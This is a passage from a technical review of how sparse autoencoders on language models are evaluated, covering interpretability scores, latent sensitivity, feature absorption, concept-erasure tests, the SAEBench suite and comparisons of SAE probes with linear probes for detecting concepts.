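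A faster approach replaces the judge with a measure of similarity. Paulo and Belrose turned each passage into a vector with a small embedding model and tested whether the passages that activate a latent lie closer to each other than to other passages. The test was weak, with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.70 for the strongest tenth of activations and close to chance for the rest, probably because the embedding model attends to the whole passage and not to the token on which the latent fires.

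Image researchers have gone furthest in this direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a separate image encoder to score a unit by the average similarity of the images that activate it, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, object that such a score depends on the encoder's quirks. Their alternative treats each latent as either on or off and measures how coherent the inputs that activate it are, without an outside encoder. They report that it depends less on the encoder's geometry and still agrees with established measures.

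### Latents that stay silent

All these scores start from text on which the latent fires. Even if they show that all of this text consists of harmful requests, for example, the latent may fail to fire on other harmful requests. A latent's sensitivity is the probability that it fires on text similar to its activating examples.

The usual test passages rarely reveal that a latent misses cases its description covers. Suppose one passage in 1,000 contains a harmful request and the latent fires on only half of those passages. If the judge sees 50 random passages on which the latent doesn't fire, there is only about a 2.5% chance that any of them contains a harmful request. The description "harmful requests" will therefore nearly always get an excellent score, but someone who uses the latent to detect harmful requests will miss half of them.

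Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without written descriptions of the latents. For each latent, they collected 15 short excerpts on which it fires, 10 of them from its strongest activations. They had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts and counted how many activated the latent. When they added automatically generated descriptions to the prompt in early trials, the new texts activated the latents less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

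The main test used a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 latents drawn at random, 2,061 remained after filtering out those that fire very rarely or stop firing on shortened excerpts. Most of these had high sensitivity, but sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with the automated interpretability score. Among 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

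Tian and colleagues ran a blinded check on 102 texts to test whether the new texts were bad imitations. Human raters saw a latent's real excerpts beside one more text, without knowing where that text came from. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the real excerpts, compared with 83% of additional real excerpts. They rated every text written for a different latent as unrelated or only weakly related. The failures were therefore mostly due to the latents, not to poor imitation.

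About 6% of well-described latents had poor sensitivity, but the filters probably make that figure too low. They removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent autoencoders, and those that remained are more common and perhaps simpler. Sensitivity also fell with width. It averaged 0.92–0.94 in Gemma Scope autoencoders with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and it was lower in wider dictionaries across all seven designs in a separate set. Reconstruction error also falls with width, so ranking autoencoders by the two measures gives opposite results.

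Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, instead attributed lower sensitivity to a larger k. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 at three widths and three values of k, and checked whether a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. For latents that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128, while width made almost no difference. Their explanation is that a larger k leaves more latents with values close to the cutoff for selection, so a small change of wording can push a latent out of the active set.

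Tian and colleagues had found the opposite, that sensitivity rose slightly with L0 and fell with width. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which is right. Huang and colleagues tested widths only up to 12,288 and call a latent rare if it fires on 0.5% of activations, while Tian and colleagues included latents that fire a few times per million tokens. Huang and colleagues also point out that paraphrasing can remove the word or construction a latent detects, in which case the latent should not fire. Both studies found, however, that a latent with a clear description can fail to fire on text that fits the description.

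### Averages over latents

The usual score for a whole autoencoder is a plain average over its latents, or over a random sample of them. This gives a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens the same weight as one that fires on every fifth token. Take an invented autoencoder with 10,000 latents:

| Group | Number of latents | Score of each | Share of tokens on which each fires | Average number active per token |
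|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and clear | 9,900 | 0.9 | 0.01% | 0.99 |
| Frequent and unclear | 100 | 0.2 | 20% | 20 |

If s is a latent's score and p is the share of tokens on which it fires, the two averages are:

```
plain average    = (sum of s) / (number of latents)
                 = (9,900 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.2) / 10,000       ≈ 0.89

weighted average = (sum of p × s) / (sum of p)
                 = (0.99 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.2) / (0.99 + 20)    ≈ 0.23
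```

The sum of p is L0, so a typical token here has about 21 active latents, and 20 of them will make little sense to someone who looks them up. The plain average of 0.89 does not reflect this.

Smith and colleagues argued for the weighted average in March 2025. A researcher who runs a prompt through the model wants the active latents to be interpretable, and the weighted average measures that. In their extreme example, an autoencoder has one latent for each dimension of the activation vector, which is enough to reconstruct everything, and each remaining latent fires on one specific pair of adjacent words. With 512 dimensions and 131,072 latents, the latents that do the reconstruction make up 0.4% of the dictionary. The word-pair latents are easy to describe, so the plain average would be excellent.

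On their Gemma autoencoders, the weighted averages showed patterns that the plain averages had hidden. Scores fell as L0 rose for nearly all designs. At every sparsity level, latents that fired more often tended to score lower. A modified JumpReLU design that penalises very frequent latents was an exception to the trend and scored better at high L0, with slightly higher reconstruction error.

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether that counted as progress. Frequent latents may represent something real that nobody can interpret yet, and the penalty may just split one unreadable latent into several that fire less often and are no clearer. The weighted average is also hard to estimate from a random sample. In the invented example, 1% of the latents carry 95% of the weight, so a random sample of 500 would include only about five of them, and the result would depend heavily on which five. A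 careful study would sample frequent latents more heavily.

Zhang and Wang looked for the same problem across more than 600 autoencoders. They measured each latent's average share of the total activation on a token, which reflects both how often and how strongly it fires. The quarter of latents with the largest shares scored 61.8% on their ranking test, against 64.1% for the rest. The gap appeared in 65% of the autoencoders and persisted when they matched latents by how often they fired, but it was not significant for Gated or JumpReLU autoencoders. This gap of 2.3 points is far smaller than the one in the invented example, but an average over a quarter of the dictionary could easily mask low scores among a few very active latents. The ten most frequent latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on a token, and more than 30% in some autoencoders.

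### What a high score supports

With well-chosen test passages, a high score is good evidence that a short description predicts where a latent fires, but not that the language model uses the latent's direction. A latent could track French text perfectly and get the same score even if no later layer used its direction. A high score also doesn't show that training the language model produced the pattern. In SAEBench, autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights scored only slightly lower than those trained on the real model.

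Paulo and Belrose call simulation entirely correlational. Some researchers have tried to address this by steering with a latent and scoring how well a description predicts the effect on the output. This score can be low even for a latent whose activating text is easy to describe, which is one reason a label may be a poor guide to steering.

In an earlier paper, Paulo and Belrose tried a test like the one in which Gao and colleagues spliced in activations predicted from token patterns, but they predicted the activations from written descriptions instead. Their results were mostly negative.

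## Benchmarks built from concepts known in advance

Interpretability ratings start from a latent and look for its meaning, but researchers can also start from a concept that the language model almost certainly represents and look for a matching latent. Nobody has a full list of a model's features, but in some settings researchers know some of them. A model that predicts legal chess moves needs to track where the pieces are, and a model that can name the country a city is in must represent that fact. Gao and colleagues' probe loss, which used 61 labelled tasks, was an early test of this kind. Several teams developed more demanding tests between May and November 2024, and some of the same researchers collected several of these in SAEBench.

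### Chess and Othello positions

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Neither model received the board position, yet the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the board from both models' activations. The team could therefore list many of the concepts in advance. There were 768 for chess, one for each of 12 piece types on each of 64 squares (such as "there is a knight on f3"), and 128 for Othello.

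The team trained more than 500 autoencoders on each model and scored them in two ways. Both use the F1 score, which combines a latent's precision with its recall (here, the share of true cases on which it fires):

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

**Coverage** takes the highest F1 score that any single latent achieves for each board property, then averages these scores over all the properties. **Board reconstruction** combines latents. On 1,000 games, the team listed for each property every latent that was right at least 95% of the time when it fired. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property held whenever any latent on its list fired, and compared the predicted boards with the real ones.

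Suppose a latent fires on 30% of the positions with a knight on f3 and on no others. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.3 and its F1 score is 0.46, so it contributes little to coverage. If three similar latents catch the remaining 70%, the four together reconstruct that square perfectly. The best scores were:

| Test | Linear probe | Autoencoder on the trained model | Autoencoder on a model with random weights |
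|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The low scores on models with random weights show that the autoencoders captured something the trained models had learned. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that few latents represent one piece on one square. More of them seem to represent particular arrangements, which together are enough to work out most of the board. Linear probes were trained on labelled examples of every property, so their scores are more useful as an upper limit than as a competing result. Those scores show that nearly all of the information was available in linear form, and Karvonen and colleagues concluded that the autoencoders had not captured all of it.

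The new scores also showed differences between autoencoders that the older measures missed. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on loss recovered and L0, but the wider ones had better board scores. The measures otherwise agreed, since the best board scores came from autoencoders at the bend of the frontier, where adding more latents starts to help less. The team acknowledged that the tests apply only to the two games and that researchers chose the properties using their own knowledge of the games.

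### Names in a sentence

Ordinary language is not as tidy as a chessboard, but a narrow task can come close. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified which of the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, carry out this task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) described each such sentence by three attributes: the name that appears once (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of them comes first.

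They then built a dictionary with labels, so that they would have something to compare an autoencoder with. The direction for "Mary appears once" is the average activation over all sentences with that property, minus the average over all sentences. Each activation is then roughly a sum of four terms:

```
activation ≈ overall average + direction for the single name
                             + direction for the repeated name
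                             + direction for the order
```

To change Mary to Anna, the researcher subtracts the direction for Mary and adds the direction for Anna. Makelov and colleagues judged such an edit by whether the model then made the same prediction as when they inserted the real activation from a sentence about Anna. With edits from the labelled dictionary, the predictions matched more than 80% of the time. This shows that a good sparse dictionary for the task exists, so the model doesn't explain why an autoencoder does badly.

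The team tested the autoencoders against this standard in three ways. First, they replaced activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions to see whether the model could still do the task, then removed the reconstructed part to see whether the model failed. Second, they searched for a few latents to add or remove that would bring an activation as close as possible to the one for the edited sentence. The search ignored what the latents meant and could choose different ones for each sentence, so it did not penalise a dictionary for dividing the task differently from the researchers. Third, they looked for simple descriptions of each latent using the three attributes or combinations of them, and scored the best description by F1.

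Autoencoders trained only on sentences of this type made worse copies than the labelled dictionary, though still usable ones, and those trained on general web text were notably worse. Both had many latents with clear descriptions, and keeping only those latents often preserved much of the model's performance. Both gave poorer control. The task-trained autoencoders could edit the order of the names, and to a small extent the single name, by changing two to six latents, whereas the labelled dictionary swapped one direction for another. Autoencoders trained on web text often needed changes to 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect.

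A control with random directions makes the second result look worse. Makelov and colleagues trained some autoencoders on the task with their decoder directions fixed at random starting values. Ordinary task-trained autoencoders did much better than this control, but those trained on web text merely matched it. The control had the advantage of training on task sentences, so the tie doesn't mean the web-trained directions were worthless. The team also did little tuning and expected more would help.

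They also found a problem they called **feature occlusion**. At one attention head, both names affected the model's answer, but the autoencoders learned many clear latents for the single name and few for the repeated one. The vectors representing the single name were slightly longer, and when the team shortened them, the autoencoders found more latents for the repeated name. An autoencoder can therefore miss a concept that the model uses because the same activations contain a slightly stronger one.

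### Facts about cities

Researchers can rarely learn how a model does a task in enough detail to build a labelled dictionary. RAVEL, a set of prompts about the attributes of cities and other entities, requires only that the model can recall the facts. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) used it to test whether latents represent a city's country separately from its continent.

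One benchmark runs GPT-2 small on a prompt about Paris and another about Tokyo, and copies the values of selected latents from the Tokyo run into the Paris run. If those latents encode only the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. The score is the average of two accuracies, how often the country changes and how often the continent stays the same. A training procedure chooses which latents to copy, using pairs drawn from 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small can name correctly.

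Chaudhary and Geiger compared four public autoencoders with the plain entries of the activation vector, which they call neurons. As a ceiling they used distributed alignment search, which learns directions for the country and continent from labelled examples. The scores for changing the country and keeping the continent were:

| Method | After layer 1 | After layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 94 | 94 |
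| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI autoencoder (TopK) | 73 | 70 |
| Joseph Bloom's autoencoder (ReLU) | 43 | 64 |
| Two autoencoders from Apollo Research | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |

The scores for changing the continent and keeping the country were within five points of these. Only the OpenAI autoencoder did about as well as neurons, and nothing scored close to the ceiling.

The neuron score is less impressive than it looks because the procedure copied 89% of the entries. This changed the country 96% of the time but left the continent intact only 46% of the time. Copying everything would always change the country and would preserve the continent only when the two cities share one. The OpenAI autoencoder reached its score of 73 in much the same way, by copying about seven in ten of its active latents. Neither method really separated the two facts. The ceiling shows that the model has separate directions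 for them, but finding those directions took labels that the autoencoders didn't have. GPT-2 small is also a weak model, and 40 cities is a small sample, so the study is better evidence about these four autoencoders than about sparse autoencoders in general.

### Feature absorption

A latent can clearly track a concept but fail to fire on some inputs where the concept is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found this by studying the first letters of words, which are trivial to check. In a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,000 latents, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short". Latent 1085 fires there instead, and its activating examples are all variants of the word "short".

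The model still represents the fact that "short" starts with S, through latent 1085. This latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe finds for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it adds a similar amount of the concept. Chanin and colleagues found that removing latent 1085 hurt the model's ability to spell "short" far more than removing any other latent. After they took the "starts with S" component out of latent 1085, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. They call this **feature absorption**, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

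This lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1 on the token "short". Two separate latents would each fire at 1, for a penalty of 0.4 with the λ of 0.2 from the earlier example. One latent pointing halfway between the two directions copies the same activation by firing at about 1.41, for a penalty of 0.28. The merged latent for "a date in a French article" also lowered the penalty, but it was useful only when French text and a date occurred together. A merged latent for "short" works every time the token appears, because "short" always starts with S. The general "starts with S" latent then has to stay silent on "short", or the copy would include that direction twice.

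Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four invented features in a space of 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent did not fire if the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

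"A is for Absorption" measured absorption in real autoencoders by collecting the tokens on which a linear probe identified the first letter correctly but none of the main latents for that letter activated. It counted a token as a case of absorption if one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect on the model's spelling than the rest. Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. No autoencoder matched the linear probe at identifying first letters. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorption or where the main latent activates weakly. The method also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because later layers have already moved the spelling information to another token.

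Absorption is different from feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace one general latent. For example, one autoencoder had separate latents for lower-case and upper-case L. Chanin and colleagues did not think splitting was necessarily a problem, because a researcher can find both latents and use them together. Absorption is harder to notice, because someone looking at the strongest examples of latent 6510 will see only words that start with S. Absorption may also explain part of the low sensitivity that Tian and colleagues later found in well-described latents, and why sensitivity was lower in wider autoencoders.

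### Removing one concept and keeping another

Two further tests measure whether deleting a few latents removes a concept. Both are based on SHIFT, a 2024 method in which a person removes latents that seem irrelevant to a classifier's task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated SHIFT in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* and called the result **spurious correlation removal** (SCR).

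They started with short professional biographies and trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier relies on gender as well as profession, because in its training data the two always go together. The team then ranked latents by how much they contribute to a separate probe for gender, set the top few to zero, and tested the classifier on a balanced set containing men and women in both professions:

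```
SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)
```

The best possible accuracy is that of a probe trained directly on profession without the bias.

In an invented example, a classifier scores 1,000 test biographies, 250 for each combination of profession and gender, and a positive score means "professor". A latent for "university" adds 1 to the score and one for "hospital" subtracts 1. The classifier relies more on gender, so a latent for "he" adds 2 and one for "she" subtracts 2. Autoencoder A has these four latents. Autoencoder B also has a fifth, "woman scientist", which replaces "university" and "she" on the 125 biographies of female professors in the sciences and contributes their sum, −1. We remove "he" and "she", the two latents that matter most for gender.

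| Biography | Number | Score before | Score after, A | Score after, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | 250 | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Female professor, arts | 125 | −1 (wrong) | +1 | +1 |
| Female professor, sciences | 125 | −1 (wrong) | +1 | −1 (wrong) |
| Male nurse | 250 | +1 (wrong) | −1 | −1 |
| Female nurse | 250 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Before the removal, the classifier is right on 500 biographies, or 50%. After removal with autoencoder A, it is right on all of them, so A's SCR score is 1 if the best possible accuracy is 100%. After removal with B, it is right on 875, so B's score is (0.875 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.75. Both autoencoders reconstruct the activations perfectly, but B uses an average of 1.875 latents per biography against 2 for A. B therefore does better on the reconstruction–sparsity frontier but worse on SCR.

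SCR needs data in which two labels are entangled, which are hard to find. **Targeted probe perturbation** (TPP) needs only a set of texts sorted into classes, such as professions. Researchers train one probe per class, find the latents that matter most to it, set them to zero, and record how much accuracy each probe loses. Written so that a higher score is better:

```
TPP = average loss of accuracy for the class whose latents were removed
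      − average loss of accuracy for the other classes
```

If removing the latents for "accountant" lowers the accountant probe's accuracy from 95% to 70%, and the probes for other professions lose 2 percentage points on average, the accountant class contributes 0.25 − 0.02, or 0.23, to the score.

Karvonen and colleagues checked whether the scores behave as a measure of quality should. Both scores rose on average during training, and SCR reached 85% of its final value after a tenth of the training. Both also ranked TopK and JumpReLU above the ReLU design. The team warned, however, that the scores depend on the researchers' guesses about what an autoencoder should learn. They also warned that nobody knows how many latents a good autoencoder should use for one concept, so the number to remove is somewhat arbitrary.

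### Eight metrics in one suite

Karvonen and colleagues put SAEBench online in December 2024 and described it in a paper in March 2025. It combines several of these tests with the older measures, so that people developing new designs do not have to rely on the frontier alone. A full run takes one to two hours per autoencoder. The table lists its eight metrics, some in modified form.

| Metric | How the score works |
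|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Prediction quality with the copy in place of the activation, on the zeroing scale |
| Automated interpretability | How accurately GPT-4o-mini, using its own description of a latent, picks out the passages that activate it |
| k-sparse probing | Accuracy of a probe limited to one, two or five latents, over 35 yes-or-no tasks such as language, profession and sentiment |
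| Feature absorption | Share of the first-letter concept that latents other than the main ones carry |
| RAVEL | Average success at changing one fact about a city or Nobel laureate and preserving the others |
| Unlearning | How far accuracy on hazardous biology questions falls when researchers force biology latents to negative values, with accuracy on unrelated subjects held at 99% or more |
| SCR | Accuracy regained when researchers remove the latents for a misleading cue |
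| TPP | Accuracy lost on the intended class, minus accuracy lost on the others |

The unlearning test adapts an earlier study of whether autoencoders can remove knowledge from a model. The absorption test no longer depends on removing latents and checking how the model's spelling changes, so it works at every layer. It also counts partial absorption. If the main latents supply 60% of the "starts with S" signal on a token and other latents supply 40%, that token scores 0.4.

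The team trained more than 200 autoencoders on activations from the middle layers of two models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They used seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, P-annealing and Matryoshka. P-annealing starts with the usual sparsity penalty and gradually changes it during training into one closer to a count of active latents. The dictionary widths were about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000, compared with the usual 20 to 200. All the autoencoders were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

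### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders take their name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed them to prevent absorption and the related fault of merging independent concepts. Their main autoencoder has 65,536 latents, but training also requires the first 2,048 to copy the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, then 14,336, then 30,720, and finally all of them:

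```
loss = sum, over the nested sizes m, of ‖x − (copy made from the first m latents)‖²
       + a small term that keeps latents from going unused
```

A latent has one activation per token, and every nested copy that includes the latent uses that value. In the "short" example, suppose the smallest copy contains only the latent for "starts with S". If the latent fires on "short", this copy misses only the "short" direction and has a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the copy misses both directions and has an error of 2. Absorption still lowers the penalty by 0.12, but it now raises this copy's error by 1, so training should favour a general latent that fires on every token it describes. Specific latents can still appear later in the order, where they add detail.

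On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues compared the nested design with BatchTopK:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

The Matryoshka design lost two points of explained variance and nearly eliminated absorption on this test. At larger L0, the language model's loss was about the same with either design's reconstruction in place, although the Matryoshka reconstruction was less accurate. The team thought this might mean that Matryoshka latents capture more of what the model uses. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In one with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the general one no longer fired on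 that name. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general one that still fired on the name.

Training with five nested sizes took about 50% longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting keeps early latents general but does not guarantee that the same useful latents appear in every training run or at every sparsity level.

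### Different winners on different metrics

SAEBench ranked BatchTopK first on the frontier at an L0 below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka was best on five of the eight metrics (k-sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP), especially at an L0 of 40 to 200. On SCR and absorption, nested designs led by 30% to 40%. Anyone choosing by the frontier would have passed over Matryoshka, even though it was best at separating concepts. Gated also beat P-annealing on loss recovered but trailed it on absorption.

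Width had opposite effects on different metrics. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the results on Gemma 2 2B were:

| Metric | Most other designs | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Better |
| Absorption | Worse | Slightly worse |
| SCR | Worse | Generally better |

Designs without nesting probably get worse as they widen because wider dictionaries split and absorb more concepts, leaving no small group of latents that contains all of any one concept. The SCR test may also put wider dictionaries at a disadvantage, because it removes a fixed number of latents, 20 in the main results, which is a smaller share of a wider dictionary. The team repeated the test with budgets from 5 to 500 latents and reported that designs without nesting still got worse, though one plot shows the ReLU design improving from the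 lowest scores of any design. The wider autoencoders also had no more training data than the narrow ones. Gemma Scope's autoencoders showed the same pattern, with absorption, SCR and TPP scores getting worse up to a million latents. Wider dictionaries had done better on chess and Othello, but those had at most 8,192 latents.

Matryoshka autoencoders often lost their advantage above an L0 of 200, and they had no lead on SCR for Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that small models represent professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work. The old ReLU design, which was worst on the frontier, gave the best one-latent probes when its L0 was above 200. Scores on RAVEL and TPP rose with L0 and peaked above 400, where most researchers would consider an autoencoder too dense to interpret. The team found no L0 that was best for every task and suggested 50 to 150 as a compromise.

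Several of the metrics distinguish between autoencoders less well than these rankings suggest. Probing scores varied little across designs, widths and sparsity levels, though every autoencoder clearly beat the 65% accuracy of a probe on a single entry of the residual stream. The unlearning test relies on one set of biology questions because Gemma 2 2B did too poorly on the others. Chanin's 2026 audit found SCR and TPP unreliable.

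The team also trained autoencoders on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights. Autoencoders from the trained model did clearly better on probing and SCR but only slightly better on automated interpretability, and those from the random model scored higher on TPP. The team cautioned that TPP measures changes within one model, and that probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. These are fair reasons to use TPP for comparing designs on the same model, but a good TPP score does not by itself show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

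Karvonen and colleagues wrote that baseline methods outperform autoencoders on several SAEBench tasks, and that they kept those tasks to cover a range of abilities. On RAVEL, for example, a method trained with labels reached 0.87, which the team used as the ceiling. SAEBench was therefore mainly a way to compare autoencoders with one another, and a top score on it is not a reason to prefer an autoencoder to a simpler method.

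The team also chose not to combine the eight metrics into a single score. The metrics use different scales and have different amounts of noise, and any weighting would be arbitrary because users want different things. For example, a user would choose BatchTopK at low L0 to get accurate copies but Matryoshka to delete a concept cleanly.

### Most of the dictionary has no label

All of these tests depend on concepts that a researcher thought of and could label. In SAEBench, one-latent probing uses at most 35 latents, one per task. The absorption test concerns 26 letters. SCR and TPP, at 20 latents per concept, involve at most a few hundred more. Together, these tests involve less than 1% of the latents in a dictionary of 65,536. SAEBench describes the labelled concepts as a small subset of what language models encode, and gives this as one reason for the noise in some scores.

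The labelled concepts are things like professions, programming languages, star ratings and first letters, for which large labelled datasets already existed. An autoencoder could do well on all of them and still poorly represent rarer concepts that someone auditing a model would care about more. Makelov and colleagues pointed out that tests built on human categories may also give a low score to a dictionary that describes the model correctly in other terms, so they let their search for edits use any latents, whatever they meant.

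Loss recovered and automated interpretability do not need labelled concepts, so they cover more of the dictionary than benchmarks that do. Loss recovered depends on every latent that fires, and the interpretability score comes from a random sample of 1,000 latents.

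## Detecting concepts: sparse autoencoders against linear probes

To find out whether an engineer should use an autoencoder, researchers have to compare it with a simpler tool on the same task. Between October 2024 and March 2025, three teams did this for detection, the task of deciding whether a text contains a concept chosen in advance, such as a request for help with something harmful. The simpler tool was usually a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations.

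### Why detection looked like a good test

Detection has practical uses outside interpretability. Researchers already train probes to look for signs of deception or untruthfulness in a model's activations. Probes also take little compute to run, because the model has already computed the activation vector and the probe only has to take a weighted sum of its entries. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a task that they could score objectively, that other people cared about and on which autoencoders might have an advantage.

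In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected latents to help when labelled examples are few, unbalanced or wrong, or when the texts to be classified differ from those used for training. They did not expect an advantage on easy problems, because an autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out part of the activation, and a probe on the original activation can use the missing part.

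An activation vector in Gemma 2 9B, the main model in both studies, has about 3,500 entries. If a researcher has only 20 labelled examples, countless weightings of those entries will separate them perfectly, and most of these weightings rely on coincidental features of the 20 texts. A sparse autoencoder represents each token with only about 100 active latents. If one of them stands for the concept, a probe restricted to a few latents should find it and be less able to fit coincidences. Wrong labels should also do less damage, because a latent for French text activates on French even when the labels are wrong, while a probe with thousands of free weights can fit the errors.

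Kantamneni and colleagues call such a probe an SAE probe. To build one, researchers run the labelled texts through the language model and the autoencoder, then rank the latents by the difference between their average activation on positive and on negative examples. A latent that averages 3.0 on French texts and 0.1 on the rest has a difference of 2.9. The researchers keep the top k latents and train a linear classifier on those alone. The SAE probe therefore uses labels too, but it applies them to latents that the autoencoder learned without labels.

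### Anthropic's first results

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described early experiments at Anthropic in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* and asked readers to treat them like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. On a synthetic dataset about biological weapons, they found that classifiers built on latents could slightly outperform those built on activations. They also reported that the latent classifiers had an advantage on data unlike the training data, but they tested this on a single dataset and gave no margins of error.

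The advantage depended on pooling. The evidence may appear at any token in a prompt, so the team trained the classifier on each latent's highest value across the prompt. For comparison, they pooled the entries of the activation vector in the same way.

Pooling the entries looks even-handed but can destroy information. Take the invented three-dimensional model from earlier, in which "French text" points along (0, 1, 0) and "a date" along (−0.8, 0, −0.6). Suppose a prompt has two tokens, one with French text at strength 2 and one with a date at strength 1:

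| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | "French text" latent | "A date" latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token with French text | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Token with a date | −0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Highest value | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The pooled entries are exactly what a prompt with no date would produce, so no classifier could detect the date from them, but the pooled latents still show it. Kantamneni and colleagues argued that individual entries of an activation vector are generally unlikely to have a special meaning, and that a classifier on pooled entries works poorly. A linear probe can avoid this problem by combining each token's entries before comparing tokens, so the weakness is specific to the pooled-entry baseline.

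### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, choosing a wide range to avoid testing only where autoencoders were likely to do well. Some are simple, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room" or which programming language a piece of code uses. Others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, or whether the second half of a prompt follows logically from the first.

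Their main experiments used Gemma Scope autoencoders on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with SAE probes of 16 and 128 latents on the last token of each text. They compared these with five methods that work directly on activations:

- logistic regression, a standard linear probe
- logistic regression on the few directions along which the activations vary most (PCA regression)
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
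- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a small neural network

They tuned each method's settings on the labelled data. With more than 128 examples, they held out a fifth of them as a validation set. With fewer, they repeatedly trained on most of the examples and checked on the rest.

The simplest comparison would count how often the best SAE probe beats the best baseline on the test data. But someone with a real problem has to choose a method before seeing the test results. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated that choice in a procedure they called the "quiver of arrows", in which each method is an arrow. They picked the baseline with the highest validation score and recorded its test score. Then they added the SAE probes to the quiver, picked again by validation score and recorded the new test score:

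```
gain = test AUC of the method chosen from baselines and SAE probes
       − test AUC of the method chosen from baselines alone
```

Here are four invented datasets, with only one baseline for simplicity:

| Dataset | Linear probe, validation / test | SAE probe, validation / test | Chosen when both are available | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.87 | Linear probe | 0 |
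| B | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.83 | SAE probe | +0.04 |
| C | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.81 | SAE probe | −0.05 |
| D | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.80 | Linear probe | 0 |

The SAE probe has the better test score on B and D. A researcher who picked the method with the higher test score each time would report an average gain of 0.02. The quiver gives an average change of about −0.003, because the method with the higher validation score had the lower test score on C and D. An SAE probe that sometimes scores higher is of little use if researchers can't tell in advance when it will.

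The team ran the test under ordinary conditions and in four harder ones:

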